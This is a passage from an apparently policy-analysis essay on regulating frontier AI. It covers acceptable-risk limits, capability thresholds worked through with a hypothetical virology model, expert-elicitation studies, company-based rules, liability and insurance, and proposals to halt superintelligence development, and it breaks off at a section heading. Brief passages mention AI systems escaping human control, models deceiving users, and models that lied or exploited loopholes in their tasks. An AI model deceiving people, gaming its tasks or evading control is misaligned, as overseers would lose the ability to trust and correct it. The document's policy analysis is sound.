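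Near misses would provide some of the missing evidence. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report within 72 hours if they lost control of a model or someone stole its weights, even if nobody was hurt. Such incidents should be more common than catastrophes, so the Under Secretary could compare how often they happened under each IVO. They would reveal less about misuse, since a person who gets advice on growing a virus may not cause any reportable incident until the outbreak. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to check an IVO's findings. A rival IVO doing that assessment would have a good reason to look hard for mistakes, though someone in government would still have to decide which of the two was right.

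## The view that regulators should first fix an acceptable level of risk

Supporters of this view want governments to decide how much risk from frontier AI is acceptable before setting other standards. A government would limit how much AI may raise the probability of a man-made epidemic or a billion-dollar cyberattack, then derive tests, thresholds and safeguards from that limit. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power already set the acceptable risk first, and engineers then work out how reliable a wing or a pump has to be. A stated limit would also make an auditor's job easier.

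### Working back from harm

In the procedure Koessler and colleagues describe, a regulator or company first sets a limit on risk, for example that an AI system must not add more than a certain number of expected deaths a year. It then builds a risk model, which maps the ways the system's abilities could lead to those deaths and gives each step a probability. It uses the model to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the safeguards required above it must be strong enough to bring the risk back under the limit. Testers would still measure capabilities, but the threshold would be justified by the risk limit.

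Companies have mostly set thresholds without first deciding how much risk is acceptable. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies writing early safety frameworks considered whether an ability could cause large-scale harm but largely ignored how likely that was. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict as well as too lax, since an ability that sounds alarming may add little risk if the people who would misuse it can't get access to the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades the companies' policies, gave one developer a score of 8% for how well it defined its risk tolerance. The graders wanted it to state the most risk it would accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity.

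*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that in established risk management, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before it begins any analysis.

A limit on harm also lets a regulator compare different dangers. Suppose a company's cyber threshold allows ten expected deaths a year and its biology threshold allows one. Moving some of the safety budget from biology to cyber might save lives, but nobody would notice this if both thresholds described skill instead. As in a regulatory market, companies could look for the cheapest safeguards that met the limit, and the limit wouldn't go out of date when a better safeguard appeared.

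Koessler and colleagues think that companies should start experimenting with such limits, but that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set them. The European Code of Practice leaves its risk tiers to the companies. Most experts seem to dislike that arrangement. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in late 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. The statement that AI companies alone should set thresholds scored −1.43, the lowest of all. Giving that role to governments alone scored −0.42, while giving it to panels of governments, companies, academics and affected people scored 1.08.

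The experts were less sure about deriving capability thresholds from risk. The idea scored 0.54 overall. Experts from the private sector were neutral (−0.08), and the rest were mildly in favour (0.70). The survey did not include a question on whether thresholds were a good idea at all, so its results may overstate support for them.

### How other industries chose their numbers

Regulators derived the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours from accident records. These showed about one serious accident per million flight-hours, with about a tenth caused by failures of the aircraft's own systems. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which allowed one accident from system failures per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could bring it down, and divided the allowed rate by 100 to get the limit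 for each. The figure of 100 was a round guess, but the rest of the calculation depended on decades of accident reports.

According to Koessler and colleagues, American nuclear regulators started by looking at the risks of coal, the main competing way to generate electricity. Under their 1983 safety goals, reactor accidents could add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living near a plant already faced. About 5 Americans in 10,000 died in accidents each year, so the limit came to roughly 1 in 2 million a year. The regulators count people within a mile of the plant for the risk to individuals and within 50 miles for the risk to society. They use the goals mainly to decide whether nuclear plants in general need new safety measures, much as Koessler and colleagues would use a risk limit to set capability thresholds.

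Britain uses two limits. In its nuclear industry, a member of the public's yearly risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they were worth. Engineers call this "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The operator of a plant in this middle band would probably have to buy a £1 million filter that was likely to save a life, but not a £1 billion one. British regulators looked at everyday risks, such as driving, to choose such limits.

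With a middle band, the regulator doesn't have to treat a risk just above the limit as intolerable and one just below it as negligible. Critics find ALARP vague and think it can stifle innovation. The experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey favored the overall structure, rating the upper limit 1.25, the lower limit 0.91 and the rule for the middle band 0.90.

Many regulators have copied an acceptable level of risk from another industry. A limit of 1 in a million a year on an individual's risk of death is common in several fields, but there is much less agreement on limits for disasters. Koessler and colleagues cite a review in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Frontier AI rules are mostly about disasters, so precedent is less helpful for choosing their thresholds.

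### Behaviour, expert judgment or public choice

In 1969 the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr proposed that regulators infer what risk is acceptable from what people already do. If millions of people drive to work knowing that some drivers will die, they have in effect accepted that risk in return for the benefit. Starr compared accident statistics with estimates of benefits and concluded that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them, such as living near a power station. By that reasoning, the limit should be stricter for the risk that a chatbot helps someone start an epidemic than for the risk that it gives bad mountaineering advice, because people who follow the advice have accepted some risk and the epidemic's victims have not.

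The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues objected that behaviour shows only what people put up with. A driver may want a safer car that nobody sells, or may not know how dangerous the road is. In 1978 they asked people in Oregon about 30 activities and technologies, and the respondents wanted most of them to be safer. In a later book, Fischhoff and colleagues concluded that professional judgment, formal analysis and comparison with past risks were each inadequate alone for deciding which risks are acceptable. They argued that people choose between options, each with its own benefits and drawbacks, so no level of risk is acceptable independently of the options available.

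*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticises AI companies' frameworks for neglecting this stage. It distinguishes risk tolerance, the amount of risk a society will bear, from a risk threshold, the level at which someone must act. Most companies have written down thresholds without asking anyone about risk tolerance.

The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues had no strong favourite among the ways to justify a risk limit. They rated expert opinion at 0.63, other industries' limits at 0.61 and cost-benefit analysis at 0.59. Only Starr's method got no support, at −0.02. They also valued input from academics (1.43) far more than input from the public (0.66), although the public would bear most of the risk.

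*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a survey of 933 Australians that gives some evidence of what level of risk the public would accept. Of those surveyed, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. To cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years, and a majority would accept a delay of 50 years. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

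These answers show that many people are much more cautious than the companies, but a regulator couldn't simply derive a limit from them. The other half of the sample may have been willing to accept a 1% risk, which is vastly higher than aviation regulators would allow. Many respondents therefore seem to have wanted aviation-level safety in one question and accepted far less in another, once the question described a benefit, as one would expect from Fischhoff's argument. It is also easy to support a ten-year delay in a survey that doesn't explain which medicines might be delayed.

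Noetel's headline figure of 4,000 needs similar care. Noetel compares aviation's roughly 150 deaths a year with experts' forecasts of AI catastrophe, and likens the AI risk to five airliners crashing every day. This turns a small chance of one enormous disaster into a steady daily toll. The average number of deaths may be the same, but people may not see the two as equally bad, and many regulators set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once. A better survey would ask people to choose among several complete options, each described by its risk, delay and likely benefits.

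### From a limit to a threshold

Once a society has chosen a limit, the rest can be calculated if someone can supply the inputs. Suppose a regulator will tolerate an extra 0.001 biological attacks a year, or one per thousand years. If each attack would kill 10,000 people, the limit allows an average of ten extra deaths a year. Suppose also that terrorists make 50 attempts a year, each with a 0.01% chance of success. Without AI, the expected number of successful attacks is 50 × 0.0001 = 0.005 a year, or one every 200 years.

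The limit allows this to rise to 0.006. If the number of attempts stays the same, an AI model may therefore raise the chance of success from 0.01% to 0.012%, a factor of 1.2. In general,

permitted factor = 1 + tolerated increase ÷ (attempts per year × chance of success per attempt).

Nobody knows the number of attempts, so the table shows the results if it is ten times lower or higher, with everything else unchanged. The last column assumes that Larch, the hypothetical virology model, would double an attacker's chance of success without safeguards.

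| Attempts a year | Expected successes a year without AI | Permitted factor | Share of Larch's effect that safeguards must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0005 | 3 | None |
| 50 | 0.005 | 1.2 | 80% |
| 500 | 0.05 | 1.02 | 98% |

With 5 attempts a year, the company could release Larch with no safeguards at all. With 500, it would need safeguards that almost never failed, and even a model that helped attackers very slightly would break the limit. The three rows describe the same model and tolerance for risk. An error in the chance of success would change the answer as much as an equally large error in the number of attempts, because the formula multiplies the two.

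A model could also affect the number of attempts, which testing the model wouldn't reveal. If Larch didn't improve anyone's chances but its reputation led ten more groups to try, attempts would rise from 50 to 60 and use up the whole allowance.

Companies can't easily fill in the table, because governments hold the intelligence on would-be attackers, as Koessler and colleagues point out. A regulator could give companies a figure for the number of attempts, or do that part of the calculation itself and publish only the permitted factor.

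Even then, someone would have to work out which test score corresponds to a factor of 1.2. Larch got 62% on its virology questions, but no one has measured how often would-be attackers succeed with help from a model that scores 62%.

### Asking experts for the missing numbers

When there are no records, engineers often ask experts to estimate the probabilities, and the US nuclear regulator has done this for decades. The usual method is a version of the Delphi technique, in which experts make private estimates, see and discuss one another's reasons, and then estimate again. The organisers average the second estimates and don't require the experts to agree.

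SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has tried this for cyberattacks. Its pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), examined a gang trying to get malware working inside a large American company. Forecasters had estimated that the gang would have a 25% chance of succeeding at this step without AI. The researchers showed cybersecurity experts five exercises from Cybench, a hacking benchmark, one at a time. The fastest human team took 7 minutes to solve the easiest and five and a half hours to solve the hardest. For each exercise, the experts estimated the gang's chances if it had a model that could solve that exercise but nothing harder.

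They concluded that the models of the time raised the chance from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest exercises would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The evidence for these figures is weak. Seven of the 20 invited experts finished, and the researchers discarded answers from two of the seven who had misunderstood the question. The experts had 15 minutes for each exercise, including discussion.

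The disagreement is more informative than the averages. The experts worked in two groups, and their estimates diverged. For the second exercise, the four members of one group ended up between 35% and 45%, and the three members of the other at 27% or 28%. The first group thought that many gangs lack technical skill, so a model that supplied it would help a great deal. The second thought that hacking exercises are tidy puzzles, while real attacks involve many messy problems at once. If a regulator had tolerated a rise of ten percentage points at this step, the model would have been over the limit by the first group's average and well below it by the second's. More testing of the model wouldn't have settled this, because both groups had the same test result. Murray and colleagues suggest uplift trials, which would measure the gang's task more directly.

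In SaferAI's next, much larger project, Murray, Quarks and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states (*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, 2025). For each, they multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage it does, to get an expected yearly loss in dollars. They estimated these inputs first for a world with almost no AI, using case studies and reports on known attackers, and then for attackers with AI models of different abilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the general method, which SaferAI intends for other dangers too.

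The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts covered only one of the nine attacks, ransomware against a small or medium-sized company, because that attack alone required about 50 estimates from each person. To cover all nine attacks, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five different experts, and one human checked the results.

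With the AI models of late 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine cases, most for phishing. Expected losses from espionage and from ransomware against large companies fell. The simulated experts said this was because AI tools would sometimes mislead or hinder skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues think the fall partly resulted from how the language model handled uncertainty.

In the ransomware case, where both human and simulated experts gave estimates, their probabilities differed by only 6% on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage done, were up to 70% lower than the humans'. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these gaps, and in places the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was more than ten times the language model's. The human experts also disagreed with one another much more about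 quantities than about probabilities. The number of attempts, which determined Larch's result in the table, is a quantity of this kind.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now. They published the numbers so that experts could see where they disagree, which is hard when a framework describes a risk only as "significant". That seems the right way to use them. The models can already help a government decide what to find out next. For example, they might show that an accurate count of ransomware gangs would be more useful than another benchmark.

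Some researchers have skipped the steps and asked experts to estimate the overall risk directly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. For 18 of the 24, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10% if nobody took extra precautions, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm on the same scale, such as the collapse of democratic norms.

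The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives lower figures. Its median expert saw a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. This implies a chance of roughly 15% by 2031 for all kinds of AI accident and misuse combined, while the other study's experts gave more than 10% to each of 18 separate risks. The studies' definitions differ, especially on intangible harms, but it would be hard to base a risk limit on either set of figures.

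The institute also asked experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2030 that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The median estimate was 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. A government that set its limit at 0.5% would have to forecast the pace of progress to know whether the risk was below the limit.

### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

The limit in the worked example applied only to the attacks the model would add. This is *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline. Koessler and colleagues recommend it for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, because it makes little sense to hold a model responsible for attacks that would have happened without it. They would state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. For dangers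 that only AI creates, such as a system escaping human control, there is no earlier risk to subtract.

The baseline could be a world without AI, or one that includes the models already on the market. The second choice lets the permitted risk rise with each new model. In the worked example, the first model may raise the expected number of attacks from 0.005 a year to 0.006. If the regulator then uses 0.006 as the baseline, the next model may raise it to 0.007. After ten models the figure is 0.015, three times the original, although every company stayed within the limit. A relative limit would be worse, because ten models that each added 20% to the risk would multiply it by about six.

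Fixing the baseline at a date, as OpenAI does when it compares its models with the tools available in 2021, keeps the baseline from creeping up. But once one model has added all the risk allowed above that baseline, a second equally capable model would fail, even if attackers could use the first and blocking the second protected nobody. The second model's developer could fairly object, but every developer can make the same objection about every other. The argument becomes more dangerous when companies count their rivals' unreleased models. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

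Unlike a single company, a regulator can limit the total risk from all models and order changes to those already in use. If the first model turned out to be more dangerous than expected, the regulator could require better filters on it and give the second developer some of the risk allowance this freed up. This wouldn't work for a model that anyone can download, because releasing one permanently raises the baseline risk. That is a reason to be stricter with such models from the start.

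### The objections, and a limit that informs decisions

Aviation regulators could count crashes, but AI has hardly any accident record. Koessler and colleagues accept that this is the main weakness of their proposal. Nuclear power is a somewhat encouraging precedent, since large reactor accidents have always been rare too. Engineers estimate their probability by breaking an accident into smaller failures, such as a pump stopping while its backup is being repaired, and multiplying the probabilities. Several researchers want to do the same for AI. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) review the standard techniques and how to adapt them, and Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose a full framework. But pumps fail often enough for engineers to count the failures, while few of the steps in an AI-assisted attack leave any public record.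 Attackers keep quiet about their attacks, particularly failed ones, and victims often hide them to protect their reputations.

Unlike pumps, attackers also adapt. If a company blocks one route to a dangerous answer, people look for another, so last year's success rate may be a poor predictor of next year's. Cybercrime changes quickly even without new AI models. Murray and colleagues give the example of Cl0p, a ransomware gang that used to both steal and encrypt its victims' files but now increasingly only steals them. They expect that researchers will have to keep revising and replacing their risk models. A regulator that derived a capability threshold from such a model would have to revise the threshold just as often, perhaps every year, even if the tolerated level of harm might last for decades. This weakens the claim that risk limits don't go out of date.

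A third worry is that companies will deliberately produce low estimates. Of the concerns about risk thresholds that Schuett and colleagues put to their experts, this one got the most agreement, at 1.44. If an attack has five steps and a company lowers its estimate for each by only 20%, the total falls by about two-thirds, and no single estimate looks unreasonable. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies bring in outside assessors and give each step to a different one. An assessor who sees only one step would find it hard to steer the total, though the company would still choose the assessors unless the regulator did.

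A limit on risk also leaves out benefits. A fixed limit would treat two equally dangerous versions of Larch the same, even if one sped up vaccine research and the other wrote better advertisements. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators should consider benefits when they choose the limit, which can be looser for a more useful technology. Maritime regulators have done this by calculating aviation's benefit per death and applying the same ratio to ships. They measured benefit by company revenue, which would be a poor guide for AI, since a scientific discovery may save many lives without earning its developer anything.

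A related complaint is that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for anyone to foresee its effects or for its makers to be held responsible for all of them. Koessler and colleagues would therefore apply the limits mainly to single events that cause large-scale harm and for which no company further down the supply chain could be held responsible. This makes the calculation easier but excludes slower harms such as job losses.

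Their main reply to all these objections is that risk limits should, for now, inform decisions without determining them. A company or regulator would set a capability threshold using its risk estimates alongside expert judgment and ordinary principles of safe design, such as having more than one layer of protection. It could also compare a finished model's estimated risk with the limit directly. Exceeding the limit might lead to extra tests or a report to the regulator, but not to an automatic ban. The experts in the survey largely agreed. They supported requiring a company to examine a model further before release if it exceeds a risk threshold (1.49), but their average score for a strict rule against releasing such a model was exactly zero.

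This caution is justified because estimates can differ tenfold, but it gives companies back some of the discretion that the limit was supposed to remove. Koessler and colleagues accept that a company might leave its capability threshold unchanged even after finding that it allows too much risk, because the capability is very useful or because the company has good reason to distrust the estimate. A company in a hurry to release a model could easily persuade itself of either. The limit would constrain companies more if someone else made the decision once it was exceeded. Koessler and colleagues mention that companies could be required to notify the regulator, which could then veto the release. The regulator could still allow for the weakness of the estimate, but the company would have to convince someone who had nothing to gain from the launch.

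## The view that the law should not rest on test scores

A regulator that starts from an acceptable level of risk still has to work out which test score corresponds to it. Some critics think the law should avoid that problem by attaching no consequences to scores. One group would regulate AI companies according to their size and conduct. Another would let insurers price the risk beforehand and courts punish harm after it happens. Others believe that no test can yet show a highly capable model to be safe, and want development to stop or slow down until something can.

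### Rules for companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that legal duties apply to large developers as companies, whichever models they build. Its sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A regulator could check this from accounts and budgets without testing any models. The FRONTIER Act similarly selects companies by their revenue and AI spending.

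Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. Under American law, regulators approve each drug, since a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But they supervise the whole bank, because a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight.

They also argue that "the model" is a poor target for regulation. Developers constantly adjust their models, combine them and connect them to other software, so the law would have to specify which changes produce a new model that needs a new test. Ball returned to this problem in June 2026, shortly before he joined OpenAI, in *What Should Be Done*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He writes that models may one day learn continuously and differ from user to user. If Larch, the hypothetical virology model, worked like that, its score of 62% would apply only to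 the version tested, and only on the day of the test.

Two models can also be more dangerous together than either is alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with one model that works very well autonomously but knows no secret biology, and a much weaker model that does know some. Each might look acceptable in its own test. Other dangers can arise from events unrelated to a model's abilities, such as a spy stealing a powerful training method or the company quietly abolishing the committee meant to stop a reckless release.

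Their best argument against capability thresholds is that if a high score brings new legal duties, a developer has a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. Larch's developer could avoid the 50% threshold by never giving the model a virology test. A law can make the test compulsory, as the European Code does for four kinds of risk, but the developer still has a lot of influence over how thorough the testing is. If its duties depend on its budget instead, a worrying result doesn't bring it under the law.

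AI companies' plans to automate their own research also strengthen the case for supervising the companies directly. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic intend to hand as much AI development as possible to AI over the next two years, and that people's role would eventually shrink to reading its reports. Rules that apply when a company releases a model would come too late for much of that work.

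#### What counts as good conduct

The $1 billion figure determines only which companies the law covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of possible duties for those companies without choosing among them. The lightest would require companies to report regularly on any major new abilities they have found and how they tested for them. A stricter law could require a chief risk officer or outside auditors, and the strictest could have regulators supervise AI companies as closely as nuclear plants.

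A duty to report needs no pass mark, but under any stricter rule someone has to decide which conduct is good enough. Suppose Larch's developer reports the 62% score, describes its filters and releases the model. To decide whether that was responsible, a regulator has to judge how dangerous a model with that score is, which is the judgement the threshold was supposed to settle. The comparison with banks supports this objection, because regulators supervise the whole bank but also require it to hold capital worth at least a fixed percentage of its risk-weighted assets.

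Ball would start by having private bodies audit developers against their own published frameworks. He accepts the "legitimate criticism" that companies would then be judged by rules they had written, but argues that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent safety standard and that the developers are currently best placed to try. He doubts that the government could do better soon, and wrote in June that a standard it produced the next day might be irrelevant by September. That is a good reason to delay fixing a threshold in law, but delay leaves companies with most of the discretion they have now.

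A spending trigger can also miss dangerous models. If a laboratory with a budget of $20 million could build something as capable as Larch, the law wouldn't cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that they don't have a very good answer for dangerous models built by smaller developers. They are less worried about companies splitting their spending among subsidiaries, because banking and labour law already have ways to treat related firms as one.

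Rules that start without tests can easily come to rely on them. For example, a proposal in Lawfare for an industry body that regulates its own members would initially cover any organisation with a model trained on at least 10^26 operations, but a government supervisor would eventually replace that figure with a capability test.

### Rules for harmful uses

Some critics would regulate what people do with AI rather than the models or their developers. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, prefers to apply existing laws within each industry, so that medical regulators would deal with a diagnostic chatbot and financial regulators with a lending model. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, wants lawmakers to ask "where the risk attaches" before they regulate AI in general. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) warns that if the law restricts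 access to strong models, only groups rich enough to train them or ruthless enough to steal them will have them.

These rules work best when the user controls the risk. A bank can check whether its lending model treats applicants fairly, and a regulator can fine the bank if it doesn't. The rules do much less about Larch, because growing a virus as a weapon is already a crime and another law is unlikely to deter someone planning mass murder. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that users also can't do much about a model that learned during training to deceive people, since they may be the people it deceives.

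Rules on use can also be more burdensome than rules on developers, because far more people have to follow them. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite HB 1709, a Texas bill that lawmakers considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that could materially affect someone's access to a job, a loan or another important service. As they read it, an employer might have had to write both before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm would determine who saw the ad.

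### Liability and insurance

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would rely mainly on lawsuits. He argues that developers earn money from AI while other people bear much of the risk, so the law should make developers pay for the harm they cause. Developers would then look for the cheapest ways to prevent that harm, including ways no regulator had thought of.

Weil prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its model causes even if the developer was careful. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* compares this to the law on keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite. In an ordinary negligence case, a court would have to decide whether releasing Larch after it scored 62% was reasonable. Under strict liability, the court would only have to decide whether Larch caused the harm and how much the victims lost.

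A company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, so Weil proposes punishing near misses. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and tricks 100 people into taking part, each of whom suffers $100,000 of harm. Ordinary damages would be $10 million. If the jury also found that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected cost of that risk would be $2 billion. The court would divide this among the victims, awarding each another $20 million in punitive damages.

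American courts would have trouble doing this today. They usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and are reluctant to award many times the ordinary damages. Here the multiple would be 200. Weil thinks legislatures could change these rules. The jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, which is as hard as any estimate in the risk models of the previous section. Weil replies that regulators need such estimates too, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed.

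The calculation also depends on near misses being common. If only one in ten equally risky systems led to a lawsuit, a developer would expect to pay $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk, unless courts raised the award to account for the cases that never reached them. Weil accepts that his approach works badly if there are few warnings before a catastrophe.

#### The insurer as judge

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposed that the government require developers to carry liability insurance. Insurers would look at a model's training compute, its test results and how widely the developer planned to offer it, and charge more when the evidence was unclear. An insurer that underestimated the risk would lose its own money, whereas an auditor mainly risks its reputation and its licence. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Weil and Arnold,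 2025) argues that insurance without liability probably won't make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause, so the two would have to be combined.

Under this approach, a rise in Larch's test result from 49% to 62% might increase the insurance premium, but no rule would suddenly apply at 50%. Insurers would still, in effect, set an acceptance threshold, because if none offered a premium the developer could afford, the developer would have to set aside enough capital to cover the risk itself or keep the model off the market.

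Insurers would set premiums well only for harms they could pay for. Suppose Larch has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, and its insurance pays out up to $10 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $10 million, so the premium would reflect about 1% of the risk. It would barely change if the possible damage rose to $10 trillion. Damage on this scale is plausible, since Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

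Weil concedes that insurance can't handle the worst risks alone. He argues that measures such as better security against theft reduce both small and large harms, and he wants public oversight of any risks the premium leaves out. A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make all frontier developers jointly responsible for damage that one of them can't pay for. This would raise more money and give each company a reason to care how its rivals behave. The government could cover the rest, as it does for terrorism insurance, but that would mostly help victims and do little to make developers more careful.

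Companies may also fear lawsuits less when the stakes are highest, partly because nobody could sue over human extinction. Leicht points out in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'* that a company that believes its next system will transform the world may not expect today's courts to matter afterwards.

### Stopping until safety can be shown

If neither courts nor insurers can deal with the worst outcomes, one alternative is to stop anyone from building the systems that might cause them. In October 2025, a large group of scientists and public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at essentially all mental work. Their statement, in Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, would keep the ban until scientists broadly agreed that developers would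 build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported going ahead. According to Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the organisers' poll found 64% support for this position and 5% for the status quo.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers extinction the likely result of current methods. It describes how a ban could work and argues that nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous abilities. Training produces billions of numbers that nobody can fully interpret, so good behaviour in a test doesn't show what a model will do in a very different situation. Waiting for a bad test result is also risky, because by then the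 dangerous model already exists.

Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a model that could fail a test for dangerous abilities. Supporters of a conditional pause would stop later. *Coordinated Pausing*, for example, proposes that AI developers stop when an evaluation finds a sufficiently dangerous ability. In a survey of 51 experts that it cites, 93% agreed that companies should do so.

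#### How a halt would work

The treaty's members, led by the United States and China, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones alone. The upper limit is a tenth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24, would have exceeded the treaty's limit. People could keep using existing models. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

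These limits are also compute thresholds. The treaty's drafters don't know how much training makes a model dangerous, so they set the limits low, accepting that the treaty would block many harmless models.

They would also restrict research on better algorithms. According to the estimate they use, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years it would have fallen by a factor of 3^5, or 243. A model as capable as one trained today with 10^24 operations would then need only about 4 × 10^21, and its developer wouldn't need anyone's approval. If research continued, the limits would have to keep falling until they applied to ordinary computers.

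Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would have major drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, and inspectors might learn industrial secrets. An American pause without China might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. The political will for the full treaty does not yet exist, so Scher and colleagues suggest building up to it in stages. Under a less drastic plan, described in Axios' *First look* (2026), the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown" and spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade.

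#### When to resume

Someone would eventually have to decide whether the halt could end, and that decision requires an acceptance threshold. The October statement doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus or how much risk "safely" allows. The treaty's drafters suggest conditions such as a research field with "a years-long track record" of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), agreement that its methods work, and strong controls on misuse. They treat a 10% chance of extinction as plainly unacceptable but don't say what chance would be low enough.

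The evidence would also be hard to get. While the ban lasted, researchers could try their methods only on existing models and small new ones. Methods that worked on those might not work on a superintelligence, and building a larger model to find out would break the treaty. The threshold for resuming could therefore be almost impossible to meet, or governments might lower it when they grew tired of waiting.

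Supporters can answer that this would still put governments in a better position to choose a threshold, because they could take years to decide, no company would be about to launch a product, and development would remain stopped if they couldn't agree.

Narrower bans are also hard to define. Some proposals would pause only recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Lorica asks whether such a pause would cover using a coding agent to improve a training program, or letting one run experiments and choose the best results. Without a clear definition, a company couldn't tell whether it was breaking the law.

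### What tests would still be for

None of these critics wants to abolish testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that the main job of regulation for now may be to help governments and the public understand the risks, and they see test results as an important part of that. They would cautiously consider extra duties for a developer whose model clearly showed highly dangerous abilities. Ball would also let security agencies keep testing models for the threats that the government knows most about.

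Under Weil's proposal, insurers would need tests to set their prices, and juries would need them to judge how close a near miss came to disaster. He has encouraged safety researchers to develop better ways of estimating catastrophic risk for this purpose.

Scher and colleagues use test results as warnings, citing models that lied to users or exploited loopholes in their tasks as evidence that developers can't yet control what they build. During a halt, researchers would presumably need to run many more such tests to build the track record that could end it. On this view, a test result can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe.

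Companies should have less reason to hide test results that are used only for information. Insurance would give them some reason to hide results again, because lower scores on dangerous abilities would mean lower premiums. Weil's surcharge for unclear evidence would partly correct this, since a developer that barely tested Larch would pay more than one that tested it thoroughly and found little dangerous ability.

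## What biology and chemistry tests show about danger

Regulators need to know how much they can learn from test scores about the danger of mass harm, whether they use the scores as thresholds or only as information. Biology offers the best evidence on this, because researchers have tested models on hard virology questions and also watched novices use those models in a laboratory. The results look contradictory, because models now answer the questions far better than virologists do, but the largest laboratory trial found no clear effect on whether novices could finish the work.

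### What the knowledge tests measure

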